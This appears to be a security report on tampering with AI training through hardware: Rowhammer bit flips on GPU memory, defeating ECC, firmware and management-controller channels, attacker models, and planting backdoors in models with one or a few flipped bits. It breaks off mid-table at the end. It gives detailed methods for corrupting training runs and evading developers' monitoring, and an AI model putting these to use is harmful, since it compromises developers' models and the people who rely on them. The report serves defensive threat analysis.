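# Hardware faults, bit flips and accelerator firmware as channels for tampering with AI training

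## What hardware does a training run depend on, and what would tampering with it mean?

Hardware-level tampering with AI training means deliberately changing a model through the machines that train it, without altering the developer's data or code. An attacker might flip bits in memory, hide a circuit in a chip, replace the low-level software inside a processor, or take over one of the small management computers built into servers. Most published demonstrations target finished models or small fine-tuning jobs (further training of an existing model on a modest amount of data). It is much less clear how well these attacks would work on pretraining, the long first phase in which a large model learns from trillions of fragments of text on thousands of processors.

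### One training step

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on *weights*, the numbers it learns and stores. Training repeats a short cycle many thousands of times, and nearly all of the arithmetic happens on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once.

The cycle starts with text. Reflection AI stored the text for its 501-billion-weight language model as ready-made sequences of *tokens*, integers that stand for fragments of words (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The company copied these sequences from cloud storage to a file server inside the cluster, and a loader fetched batches ahead of time so that the GPUs did not have to wait.

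Each GPU then runs its batch through the model layer by layer. Typically a layer multiplies a matrix of *activations*, with one row per token, by a matrix of weights, and the product feeds the next layer. At the end, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The *loss* is a single number that measures how badly those probabilities fit the real text. The GPU then works backwards through the layers to compute the *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the loss.

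Thousands of GPUs do this at once on different text, and usually no single GPU holds the whole model, so they have to pool their results. In the most finely divided arrangement that *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes, each GPU permanently stores only a slice of the weights. Before a multiplication, the GPUs send one another their slices to assemble the matrix they need, and they discard it afterwards. They also add up their gradient contributions, and each GPU ends with the total for its own slice.

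The *optimizer* turns that total into an update. The widely used Adam family keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square. These averages are the *optimizer state*. Leaving out some corrections, one step is

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

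where β₁ and β₂ lie slightly below 1 and set how slowly old gradients fade, η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Training keeps two versions of the weights, which matters for tampering. GPUs multiply fastest in low-precision formats such as BF16, which uses 16 bits per number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that BF16 resolves differences of only about 0.8 percent. If a weight is 0.5 and an update is 0.0001, the BF16 sum rounds back to 0.5 and the update is lost. Developers therefore keep *master weights* in 32-bit precision (FP32), apply every update to those, and make a new low-precision *working copy* for the next round of multiplications. After twenty such updates in the same direction, the master weight has moved enough to change the working copy. Reflection trained with FP32 master weights and FP32 optimizer state.

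The system periodically saves a *checkpoint*, from which training can restart after a failure. According to *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a checkpoint contains the master weights, an optimizer state about twice their size, the learning-rate schedule, the step number, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. Reflection's pretraining checkpoints took up 7.7 terabytes each, about 15 bytes per weight, and the company saved one every 250 steps. The GPUs copy their state into the host server's ordinary memory, and a separate program writes it to storage while training continues.

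| Number | Usual format | Where it sits | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Integers | Storage, host memory, then GPU memory | The next batch |
| Activations | Mostly BF16 | GPU memory | The next batch |
| Working copy of the weights | BF16 | GPU memory | A fresh copy of the master weights after each update |
| Gradients | BF16 or FP32 | GPU memory and the network | The next step's gradients |
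| Optimizer state | FP32 | GPU memory, usually one slice per GPU | Nothing at once; old values fade |
| Master weights | FP32 | GPU memory, usually one slice per GPU | Nothing; each update adds to the old value |
| Checkpoint | Mostly FP32 | Host memory, then storage | The next save, though developers can keep older ones |

A flipped bit can last much longer in some places than others. In the working copy, it lasts until the next refresh, though by then it may have distorted one step's gradients. In the master weights, it stays until later training happens to correct it, and every checkpoint saved in the meantime includes it.

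### The layers under the training code

Between the training code and the silicon lie several layers that the developer mostly did not write and rarely inspects.

*Kernels* are at the top. Each is a program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. Developers take many kernels from vendors and open-source projects, and compilers generate others, so often nobody at the developer has reviewed the instructions that reach the chip. Kernels can also have accidental faults. While moving to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, Reflection found a correctness fault in FlashAttention-4, a popular attention kernel, at a layer size that earlier versions of its model had used. Reflection compares the outputs and gradients of important kernels with those of a plain reference implementation. This would probably catch a crude malicious kernel, but could miss one that produced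 wrong results only on rare inputs.

The *driver* sits below the kernels and is the part of the server's operating system that allocates GPU memory and sends work to the GPU. The GPU also runs its own *firmware*, low-level software on small internal processors that start the chip, manage power and report errors. The next layer is the chip itself, which contains arithmetic units and caches. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the chip in the same package and hold weights, gradients and optimizer state between operations. HBM stores extra bits with the data, called error-correcting code (ECC), which are used to repair or flag some flipped bits.

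The GPUs sit in a host server with its own processor, memory, disks and start-up firmware. The server also contains a *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small separate computer that lets operators switch the server on and off, read its sensors and often install firmware, even when the server is off. Network cards carry weights and gradients between servers. In large clusters, they commonly read and write GPU memory without involving the host's processor. A *data processing unit* (DPU) is a network card with its own processors and operating system. In Reflection's cluster, a fast internal link joined the 72 GPUs in each rack at 1.8 terabytes per second per GPU, and network cards connected the racks at 400 gigabits per second per GPU.

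Tampering at a lower layer of the stack is harder to detect but also harder to target. Training code can read a number only through the driver, the firmware and the memory hardware, so someone who controls a low layer could in principle alter both a value and the evidence of the change. But the low layers hold little information about what the data represents. A memory chip stores bits at addresses, and nothing in it marks a bit as part of a particular weight in a language model.

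### How large and long current runs are

Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs in 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours. The reinforcement learning that followed, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes, used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks. Four to five times as many GPUs generated attempts as updated weights. Because the model trains on these attempts, a corrupted GPU that only generates them can still influence what the model learns.

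Other published figures are similar or higher. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes jobs of around 10,000 GPUs at ByteDance, and according to Foreman's slides, Meta's Llama 3 405B used 16,000 GPUs for 54 days. Fan and colleagues ran a two-trillion-weight model on 12,288 GPUs, but to test speed rather than to complete a training run. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs beyond roughly nine months make little economic sense, because a run started later with better chips and algorithms would have done as well by then. An attack on pretraining therefore has to survive for at least weeks and perhaps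 months.

Machines at this scale fail often. Beam's pretraining needed 103 recoveries, about one every five hours, and Llama 3 had 419 failures, about one every three hours.

### Three aims

Smith and Ingram (2025) argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that intruders who once wanted access or secrets now have reason to tamper with how an AI system behaves, by slowing it, making it less accurate, or planting hidden responses. Their survey covers AI systems in general, not pretraining in particular, but the same aims apply to training, where some require much more precision than others.

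An attacker can spoil a run with almost no knowledge of what the model's weights do. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a BF16 weight of 0.01 changes it to roughly 3 × 10³⁶, which can corrupt the whole computation within a step. Accidental faults already cause this kind of damage. In one ByteDance job, Lei and colleagues traced pronounced spikes in loss and gradient to faulty hardware. But the developer can remove the GPU and go back to a checkpoint, so a saboteur may do better to delay the run than to ruin it. A typical restart took Reflection about an hour, including the slow return to full speed, and a few additional crashes a day would look much like accidental failures.

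Weakening a model slightly takes more precision, because the errors have to be small enough to pass as noise but consistent enough not to average out over many thousands of steps. Flipping the lowest bit of that same weight changes it by less than one percent, and a single such change will almost certainly do nothing. The attacker doesn't need to know which weights matter, but does need some idea of how much error the run will tolerate and how much the developer will notice. It helps the attacker that nobody trains a second, clean copy of a frontier model for comparison, so developers have to rely on forecasts from smaller runs.

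A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a phrase that makes a coding model insert a security flaw. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of triggered inputs that produce the output the attacker wants. Planting a backdoor is far more demanding than the other aims, because the attacker has to make particular changes among hundreds of billions of weights, or bias the gradients in a particular direction, without disturbing the model's ordinary behaviour. In pretraining, they also have to do this while the weights are still changing and before anyone knows what the finished model will look like.

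### Four attackers

The weakest attacker is a *co-tenant*, a customer who runs ordinary code on the same GPU as the victim. They can see their own memory and perhaps some timing effects, and can change someone else's data only through a physical side effect such as Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory row by activating neighbouring rows very often. Co-tenancy is plausible when customers rent fractions of a GPU for fine-tuning or running models, but much less plausible in large pretraining runs. Reflection gave the main job 16 of the 18 servers in each rack and ran lower-priority work on the other two, so the two workloads shared a rack but not GPUs. However, those two servers were also the main job's spares, so anything an earlier workload managed to leave in a server's firmware could still be there when that server joined the main job.

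A *remote intruder* has broken into the cluster over the network, perhaps with stolen credentials. What they can see depends on which systems they reach. With full privileges on a training server, they could read weights and watch the loss, but they could also edit the code or a checkpoint directly, so they would have little need for hardware attacks. Those attacks are more relevant to an intruder who reaches only the management network, the BMCs or the DPUs, or who wants a foothold that survives when the operators reinstall the servers. That intruder can cut power, change settings and try to install firmware. How much further they get depends on how the firmware is protected.

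Someone who can alter equipment before delivery, in a factory, a warehouse or a lorry, has physical access that no remote intruder has. They can swap components or rewrite firmware while no one is monitoring the machine. After delivery, they can observe very little. Unless the implant can communicate, they have to fix its behaviour in advance, without knowing the model's design, which part of it the altered server will hold, or whether that server will take part in the run at all. They will probably reach only some of the machines, which leaves unaltered ones for comparison.

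A chip vendor, or a state acting through one, is in the strongest position to tamper with training. The vendor can put a circuit into every device of a generation. It also holds the keys that sign the firmware, so signature checks don't stop it, and it can send updates after delivery. It often writes the kernels and drivers too. It may know a lot about customers' workloads from support and joint engineering, though it does not automatically see their weights or data. If every device has the same flaw, called a *common-mode fault*, comparing devices would not reveal it. However, many employees could notice the tampering, every other customer receives the same product, and discovery might destroy the business.

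### What counts as effective and covert

In this report, tampering is *effective* if its intended result is present at the end, compared with the same run without tampering. For sabotage, the developer must lose the run, or lose clearly more time than it would have to ordinary failures. For weakening, the final model must be worse by more than the normal variation between untampered runs with different random seeds. For a backdoor, the attack success rate must still be high in the released model, after all remaining training, and the behaviour must be rare without the trigger.

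Tampering counts as *covert* here if the developer's ordinary checks, from delivery of the hardware to release of the model, either raise no alarm or raise one that the developer attributes to accident. Reflection's practice is a fair example of what is ordinary at a well-run company in 2026. Servers that join the cluster or return from repair must pass a stress test of at least two hours. Health checks run on every GPU server during training, and staff get an alert when the loss or gradient deviates sharply from the preceding steps. When the company moves to a new cluster, it also tests whether the step-by-step differences in loss average out to zero.

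These checks catch large errors better than subtle ones. Lei and colleagues found that most faulty-hardware incidents at ByteDance did not trigger the training software's own alarms, such as those for infinite or undefined values, and they warn that normal fluctuations in the loss can hide corruption. All of those faults were accidental. A deliberate fault could be even harder to detect, or much easier if the attacker misjudged the size of the errors.

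An attack can also stay covert when its effects are noticed. Engineers may find a GPU that computes wrong results, assume it is defective and send it back without suspecting tampering. They have still removed the GPU from the cluster, and if the developer also restores a checkpoint from before the fault, that undoes the damage.

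## Can an attacker flip chosen bits in the memory of training GPUs?

On several of Nvidia's workstation cards, a program with no special privileges can flip bits in memory that belongs to other programs. Since August 2026, researchers have been able to do this on at least one card even with error correction on. The GPUs that train large models use a different kind of memory, HBM, and the same researchers flipped no bits on the two GPU models with HBM that they tried. This offers only limited reassurance, because their first attempts on workstation cards also produced almost no flips.

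### Why activating one row disturbs the next

GPU memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows of one or two kilobytes, and thousands of rows make up a *bank*. To read anything, the memory controller has to *activate* a whole row, which copies its contents into a buffer. Each activation also makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. One activation does no harm, but many thousands in quick succession can flip a bit in a neighbouring row, an effect called Rowhammer.

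DRAM cells leak charge, so the controller regularly *refreshes* every row to restore it. To flip a bit, an attacker therefore has to make enough activations before the next refresh. On an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, measured a refresh about every 23 milliseconds and found that the weakest cells flipped after about 12,300 activations. A bank can activate a row roughly every 45 nanoseconds, so 12,300 activations take about 0.55 milliseconds. To prevent these flips, the controller would have to refresh rows about forty times as often, which would leave the memory little time for useful work.

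Manufacturers instead added a defence called *target row refresh*. A small circuit in the memory chip tracks which rows the controller activates most often and refreshes their neighbours early. The circuit can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers also access irrelevant rows to fill the tracker and keep the rows doing the damage out of it. But activations used on these decoys don't disturb the victim row. Early GPU attacks used most of their activations on decoys and flipped very few bits. Later ones flipped far more, largely because their designers worked out when the defence acts and wasted less effort on evading it.

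Newer defences count activations more thoroughly. With *refresh management*, the controller counts the activations in each bank and gives the memory extra time for refreshes once the count passes a limit. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, reports that the GDDR6, DDR5 and HBM3 standards all include it, but cites work showing that processors with DDR5 memory do not use it. Some GPU memory does have the feature, and Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Not so Refreshing*, used it as a side channel to leak information through timing. Another proposal is to keep a separate count for every row, which should prevent attackers from using decoys to overflow the tracker.

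### From eight flips to tens of thousands

*GPUHammer* was the first successful Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. With ECC off, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar hammered four banks of an A6000 for about 30 hours each and found eight flips, or 16 per gigabyte. Those flips were enough to ruin an image classifier, but the low number suggested that GDDR6 was fairly resistant.

In 2026, Hu and colleagues reported an improved method that, with ECC off, produced 758 flips per gigabyte in a systematic pass over four banks of one A6000. They then tested 17 cards of that model and flipped bits on 16. The average was 1,032 flips per gigabyte, but cards ranged from 233 to 4,051, so an attacker who knows only a card's model can infer little about its weak cells. Eight cards from Nvidia's next generation, Ada, showed no flips.

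In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues extended the problem to a consumer card, producing over 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060, but only about 18 per gigabyte on the A6000. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) produced 45 flips on an A6000 with ECC off. Both attacks matter because of how much they achieved with a single flip.

The large jump came in August 2026 with *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The team hammered four banks on each of four workstation cards for a day per bank, with ECC off, and found between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. On the A5000, the most vulnerable of the four, a new flip appeared about once a second. The strongest known attack on ordinary DDR4 memory reaches about 550,000 flips per gigabyte, so GPU memory no longer looks unusually resistant. On the same A6000, the team found 22 flips with the *GPUHammer* method and 57,247 with the new one,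 so differences between cards explain little of the increase.

| Attack | Card | Memory | ECC | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Off | 16 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Off | 758 |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Off (implied) | 18 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Off | 45 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000 | GDDR6 | Off | 72,768 |
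| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4500 | GDDR6 | Off | 75,024 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Off | 114,488 |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A5000 | GDDR6 | Off | 377,552 |

The GPUThor figures are extrapolated from four banks, which together hold half a gigabyte or less on these cards. Flip counts were similar from bank to bank, so the extrapolation is probably sound.

### From a weak cell to a chosen bit

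Even with a high flip rate, an attacker can't freely choose which bits to flip, because manufacturing variation determines which cells are weak, and most of those cells flip in only one direction. In Hu and colleagues' pass over four banks, 347 of 379 flips turned a 0 into a 1. The attacker has to find weak cells by hammering their own memory, then get the victim's data placed on one of them.

How hard that is depends on the flip rate. A gigabyte holds about 8.6 billion bits, so at the rate *GPUHammer* reports, roughly one 16-bit weight in 34 million sits on a weak cell. At the rate *GPUThor* reports for the A5000, it is about one in 1,400, which is enough for an attacker who only needs to damage some large weight. An attacker who needs to flip a particular bit of a particular weight has about a 1 in 23,000 chance per placement on the A5000, and a lower chance if the bit must flip in a particular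 direction.

An attacker has better odds if the victim's data can be moved to more positions in memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues moved it up to 50 times per model, which took about half an hour. They attacked trained image classifiers, which are quick to reload. A pretraining job normally allocates its large buffers when it starts and keeps them until the next restart, so an attacker would have far fewer chances. The attacker would also need to know which weights are in the buffer, and in a large run that depends on how the developer has divided the model among the GPUs.

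*GDDRHammer*, *GeForge* and *GPUBreach* get around these obstacles by attacking the *page table*, the record of which physical memory each program's addresses refer to. GPUs keep this table in their own memory, where a bit flip can corrupt it. If the attacker corrupts the right entry in their own table, they can edit the table and so reach every byte on the GPU. They can then read memory to find the weights and write any values they like, without relying on weak cells.

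Rowhammer is therefore a way to break in as well as to corrupt numbers, and one suitable flip is enough. With ECC off, the *GPUThor* method completed the whole process in about a minute on all four cards, whereas the *GPUHammer* method took almost 22 hours on the A6000. In *GPUBreach*, the team used their access to change a single branch instruction in the copy of Nvidia's matrix-multiplication library held in GPU memory. Every model that used the library then gave useless answers, although its weights were intact. The team tested this on finished models, but training calls the same kind of library at every layer.

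The attack can also spread to the host server. An *IOMMU* is a circuit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access. *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* can take over the host only when the IOMMU is off, which is the default BIOS setting according to *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026). *GPUBreach* works even with the IOMMU on, because it corrupts data that the GPU is allowed to write and that Nvidia's driver trusts. It gives an unprivileged program full control of the machine.

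### What error correction does with one, two and three flips

ECC stopped all four attacks that came before *GPUThor*. The usual scheme corrects single-bit errors and detects double-bit errors, because any two valid blocks of data and check bits differ in at least four bits. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues infer from the A6000's behaviour that it applies ECC to each 16 bytes separately.

If one bit flips, the block is one bit away from the original and at least three away from any other valid block, so the hardware restores the original and the program continues. If two bits flip, the block is two bits from the original and may be just as close to another valid block. The hardware can't determine which is right, so it reports an uncorrectable error. If three bits flip, the block can be one bit away from a valid block that isn't the original. The hardware then flips a fourth bit to produce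 that wrong block, records a successful correction and passes the corrupted data on. This is called silent data corruption, and Lin and colleagues saw this sequence on their A6000.

Two or three flips rarely occur in the same block. With ECC off, the four cards produced about 188,600 flips, but only 387 blocks had two flips and 2 had three. ECC would have repaired more than 99 percent of the flips, reported the 387 pairs and missed the 2 triples. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the pairs and both triples.

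The team then repeated the attack with ECC on, but only on the A6000, because the other three cards were rented and the provider did not let customers enable ECC. Hammering four banks produced 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. The uncorrectable errors occurred about once per hour of hammering, and the team estimates one every 20 minutes for the A5000.

Those proportions make it hard to alter a model unnoticed. On these cards, an uncorrectable error kills every program on the GPU and forces a reset. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours to produce, the card flags itself as due for replacement. A training job would crash dozens of times for every silent change, and operators would soon remove the card. The crashes might still suit a saboteur who only wants to slow the run down. Newer data-centre GPUs can often confine an uncorrectable error to the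 program it affects.

A patient attacker can still get past ECC. Over about four days, the team located usable double and triple flips on the A6000 without triggering them. The triple flip gave them full control of the host, with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Double flips were also usable, because the card keeps running programs for about ten milliseconds after it detects an error, and a corrupted page table works during that time. With double flips, Lin and colleagues took over the host only when the IOMMU was off.

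Nvidia has changed its advice in response. In July 2025, after *GPUHammer*, it told customers to enable ECC. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar found that ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3 to 10 percent and used about 6.5 percent of its memory, and some cloud providers left it off. *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, in The Next Web, reports that Nvidia issued a new notice on 21 August 2026. According to a summary that OSG, a research-computing consortium, wrote for its members (OSG, 2026), Nvidia now recommends ECC together with IOMMU isolation, monitoring of memory errors, a review of how customers share GPUs, and data-centre products where the stakes are higher. ECC alone no longer counts as a complete defence, and a driver update won't fully fix the problem. The IOMMU also has limits, as the team showed with one triple flip, but it blocks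 the much more common double-flip route.

### HBM and the GPUs that train large models

Reflection trained Beam on GB300s, which use HBM, as do the A100, the H100 and most other GPUs built for large-scale training. The memory chips in an HBM stack are still DRAM, which stores bits in rows of capacitors that leak charge.

Experiments have flipped bits in HBM outside GPUs. Lin and colleagues, in *GPUHammer*, cite tests of HBM2 chips with programmable hardware, which found that it took around 20,000 activations to flip a bit. That is about 60 percent more than for the weakest cells in their A6000, but at the A6000's speed it would still take less than a millisecond.

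Attacks on HBM inside GPUs have so far failed to flip bits. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar ran their attack on four banks of an A100 with HBM2e and saw no flips. The much stronger *GPUThor* attack also produced no flips in one gigabyte of an A30's HBM2. In *GPUBreach* (2026), Lin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no demonstrated attack on server GPUs with HBM.

There are at least three possible explanations, with very different implications. HBM cells may be harder to disturb. HBM's in-memory defences may work differently, so that decoys that work against GDDR6 fail. Or the cells may be flipping undetected.

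The last possibility is that cells flip but the errors are hidden, because HBM2e and later versions have *on-die ECC*, which corrects errors inside the memory chip before the data leaves it. If an attack flipped hundreds of cells in an A100, but never two in the same protected block, a program reading the memory back would get the same correct data as if no cell had flipped. That card would still be much closer to failing than one with no flips, since a somewhat stronger attack could put several flips into one block and cause visible errors. Switching off the GPU's ordinary ECC, as the *GPUHammer* team did, doesn't reveal the hidden flips, because the on-die correction is a separate layer. Researchers have already produced visible flips in DDR5 memory, which also has on-die ECC.

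EGI SVG, a security group for European research computing, lists the A100, H100 and B200 as unaffected on the grounds that they use HBM. But *GPUBreach* notes that Nvidia's security notice suggests GPUs from the Ampere generation through to Blackwell may be affected, which would include HBM models.

Rowhammer on current training GPUs is physically plausible, but these experiments did not demonstrate it. Tests in 2025 found eight flips on the A6000, and a year later the count was thousands of times higher, so early results may understate the risk. The HBM tests covered only a small part of the memory on two models, neither of which had the HBM3e that the GB300 uses. Still, *GPUThor* also failed on several newer cards with ordinary graphics memory, such as the L4 and L40, so changes in memory design may have made the attack harder.

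### Voltage and clock faults

Computation can also go wrong without any disturbance in memory. A circuit's output takes time to settle, and the clock determines when the next circuit reads it. If the voltage is too low or the clock too fast, the next circuit reads some outputs before they have settled. In *Plundervolt* (2020), Murdock and colleagues made Intel processors multiply incorrectly by using a software control meant for power management, which required administrator rights.

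A GPU's driver, firmware and on-board power circuits control its voltage and clock speed, so an attacker would need physical access, or control of the server or its management hardware, to tamper with either. Faults caused this way are hard to aim because they mostly hit whatever arithmetic is running, and a slightly larger change crashes the chip. This method might suit someone who wants to spoil or slow a training run, or perhaps to add errors at a low rate, but it is a poor way to change one chosen weight.

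### Getting code onto the GPU

Rowhammer requires the attacker's program to run on the GPU whose memory it attacks, which matters a great deal for pretraining. To damage another customer's data directly, the program also needs some of its own memory in the same bank as that data. *GPUHammer* assumes a cloud service where customers take turns using one GPU. Nvidia has a feature that divides a GPU's memory between customers, and a confidential-computing mode that gives the whole GPU to one customer. According to Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, both keep different customers' data out of the same bank and so block the attack as they demonstrated it.

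Large pretraining runs rarely share GPUs, so the attack would have to come from malicious code that the developer runs unknowingly, such as a kernel from a compromised library. But a kernel in the training process can usually write to that process's memory directly, so the attacker could just overwrite a weight. Hammering would be slower and less precise. Its one advantage is that a flipped bit looks like a hardware fault, while an unexplained write instruction is evidence of tampering for anyone who inspects the code.

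Rowhammer would be more useful to someone who can run programs on a training server but has no privileges there, for instance with a stolen account or a low-priority job. *GPUBreach* turned that kind of access into full control of a machine with only one tenant. An intruder would first have to make Rowhammer work on HBM, but if they then took over one of Reflection's spare servers this way, that server might later join the main run and give them control of 4 of its 6,144 GPUs.

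The published attacks apply much more directly to small fine-tuning jobs on rented workstation cards, where the memory is often GDDR6 and the provider may have left ECC off.

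## How can a few flipped bits plant a backdoor in a finished model?

Flipping one bit in an image classifier's weights can plant a backdoor that works on more than 99 percent of images containing the trigger, while barely reducing accuracy on ordinary images. The attacker needs a copy of the weights beforehand, and the weights must not change before the attack. The attacker must also be able to flip the chosen bit in memory without flipping many others, which is often not possible on real hardware. Researchers have also flipped bits in language models, but mostly to break them or stop them refusing harmful requests rather than to plant backdoors.

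### What one flip does to a stored number

A BF16 number has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If the exponent bits spell the integer *e* and the fraction bits spell the integer *m*, the number is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1+\frac{m}{128}\right)$$

The weight 0.05 is about 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so *e* is 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping the last of those eight bits makes *e* 123 and doubles the weight. Other bits have very different effects:

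| Bit flipped in 0.05 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.0498 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.034 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.1 |
| Second-lowest exponent bit | 0.0125 |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 0.8 |
| Any of the next four exponent bits | 0.0002 or less |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| Sign bit | −0.05 |

The highest exponent bit is 0 in any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. Each output of a layer is a sum of weights times activations, so a weight that has grown to 10³⁷ dominates the sum for almost every input. Later layers multiply or square the result until it no longer fits the number format, and the model produces undefined values or the same useless answer every time.

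A weight of 0.8 has a much smaller effect. If the activation it multiplies is usually about 0.1, the flip usually adds 0.075 to the sum. That will seldom change the answer, so the model normally behaves as it did before. But if an attacker can craft an input that drives the activation to 10, the flip adds 7.5, which may well decide the answer.

Many finished models store their weights as 8-bit integers, with a scale factor shared by a group of weights. Flipping one bit changes such an integer by at most 128, out of a range of 256 values, so it can't make a single weight enormous. This limit makes the model harder to ruin, but it hasn't prevented backdoors.

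### From wrecked accuracy to hidden triggers

Early bit-flip attacks only reduced a model's accuracy. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped one bit at a time in 19 image classifiers and measured the accuracy after each flip. In most of the models, 40 to 50 percent of the weights had at least one bit whose flip cut accuracy by more than a tenth, and some single flips cut it by over 90 percent. Flips in the exponent bits, especially the highest one, caused nearly all the harm. In the five models where the team recorded the direction of the flips, every harmful flip turned a 0 into a 1.

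*Terminal Brain Damage* simulated the memory attack using a published record of weak cells in 12 memory set-ups. An attacker who couldn't choose which bits to flip still damaged an ImageNet classifier in about 16 of 25 attempts on average, and only 6 of the 300 attempts crashed the program. However, damage on this scale is easy to notice, and the operator can reload the model.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to satisfy two demands at once. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, write them as a single quantity to minimise:

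$$\sum_i \Big[(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(f(x_i,\theta+\Delta\theta),\,y_i\big)+\alpha\,\ell\big(f(x_i+\Delta x,\theta+\Delta\theta),\,\tilde y\big)\Big]$$

Here *f* is the model, θ its weights and Δθ the changes the flips make to them. The first term measures the error ℓ on ordinary images *x* with correct labels *y*. The second measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's chosen label ỹ when the trigger Δx is present, and α sets the balance between the two. The attacker works on a private copy of the model and uses gradients to find the weights that most affect this sum. The search needs only a small set of ordinary test images, not the training data.

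Earlier solutions to versions of this problem assumed that an attacker could flip any bit. Tol and colleagues tested that assumption on real memory. In a 128-megabyte region, they could almost always find a 4-kilobyte page with a weak cell at one required position. The chance of finding a page with weak cells at two required positions was about 3 percent, and at three it was about 0.003 percent. One earlier method needed 44 flips in ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and all of them fell in the same page. Its attack success rate was 95 percent if all 44 flips were possible. In the real memory only one was, and the rate dropped to about 5 percent.

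Tol and colleagues therefore allowed at most one flip per page and spread the changes across the whole model. Flipping ten of ResNet-20's 2.2 million bits gave an attack success rate of 92.7 percent on real DDR4, the main memory in many servers and desktops. This was the first backdoor planted with real Rowhammer. Larger models needed far more flips, with ResNet-50 requiring 1,475 on ImageNet's 1,000 image classes. At the team's speed of about 0.4 seconds per flip, that would take roughly ten minutes once the attacker had mapped the weak cells.

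### One flip, and the flips nobody ordered

In 2025, two attacks cut the number of flips to one. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents OneFlip, which chooses the bit first and then designs a trigger to suit it, the reverse of the usual order. The attacker picks a weight in the final layer that one flip can raise above 1, for instance from 0.75 to 1.5, then computes a faint pattern that, when added to any image, strongly excites the neuron feeding that weight. If the pattern raises the neuron's output from 0.1 to 10, the flipped weight contributes 15 to the score of the attacker's chosen class, enough to outweigh the rest.

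Suitable weights are common. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had 789 among the 5,120 weights of its final layer. The attack needs both the flip and the trigger. On that model, the trigger alone sent 14 percent of images to the chosen class and the flip alone sent about 10 percent, the same as guessing, while the two together sent 99.96 percent. Preparing the attack took about 24 minutes for this model and three days for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

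OneFlip works on 32-bit weights, while the second attack, SoleFlip, works on integer weights. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, Luo and Zeng, 2025) reports that SoleFlip had an average success rate of 98.9 percent on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of house-number photographs, with no average loss of accuracy. For both attacks, the researchers flipped bits in real memory on two machines, where they had found 22,918 weak cells.

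However, very weak memory can make a precise attack harder, because hammering a page flips every weak cell in it, not just the one the attacker wants. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of those extra flips by running OneFlip on DDR4 modules from three manufacturers, on which between 7 and 61 percent of pages contained weak cells. The attack worked well against ResNet-20 on the module with the fewest such pages, but on the module with the most, the model's accuracy fell from 90 to 64 percent. VGG-16, a larger classifier, fell from 93 percent to between 53 and 75 percent, depending on the module. Anyone running the model would notice such a drop. The test may somewhat understate OneFlip's attack success rate, because it imposed the same trigger size and position on every method, but the trigger can't explain the loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

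The paper's own attack accounts for the extra flips. It first maps all the weak cells, then tests the combined effect of the flips to choose which part of the model to place on which page. This brought the attack success rate to about 90 percent on all three modules, but it required many more flips and visibly reduced the model's accuracy.

| Attack | Model and images | Flips | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Real memory? |
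|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 19 classifiers | 1 | No trigger | Over 90 percent of original accuracy in the worst cases | Simulated |
| Tol and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.7% | 2.7 | DDR4 |
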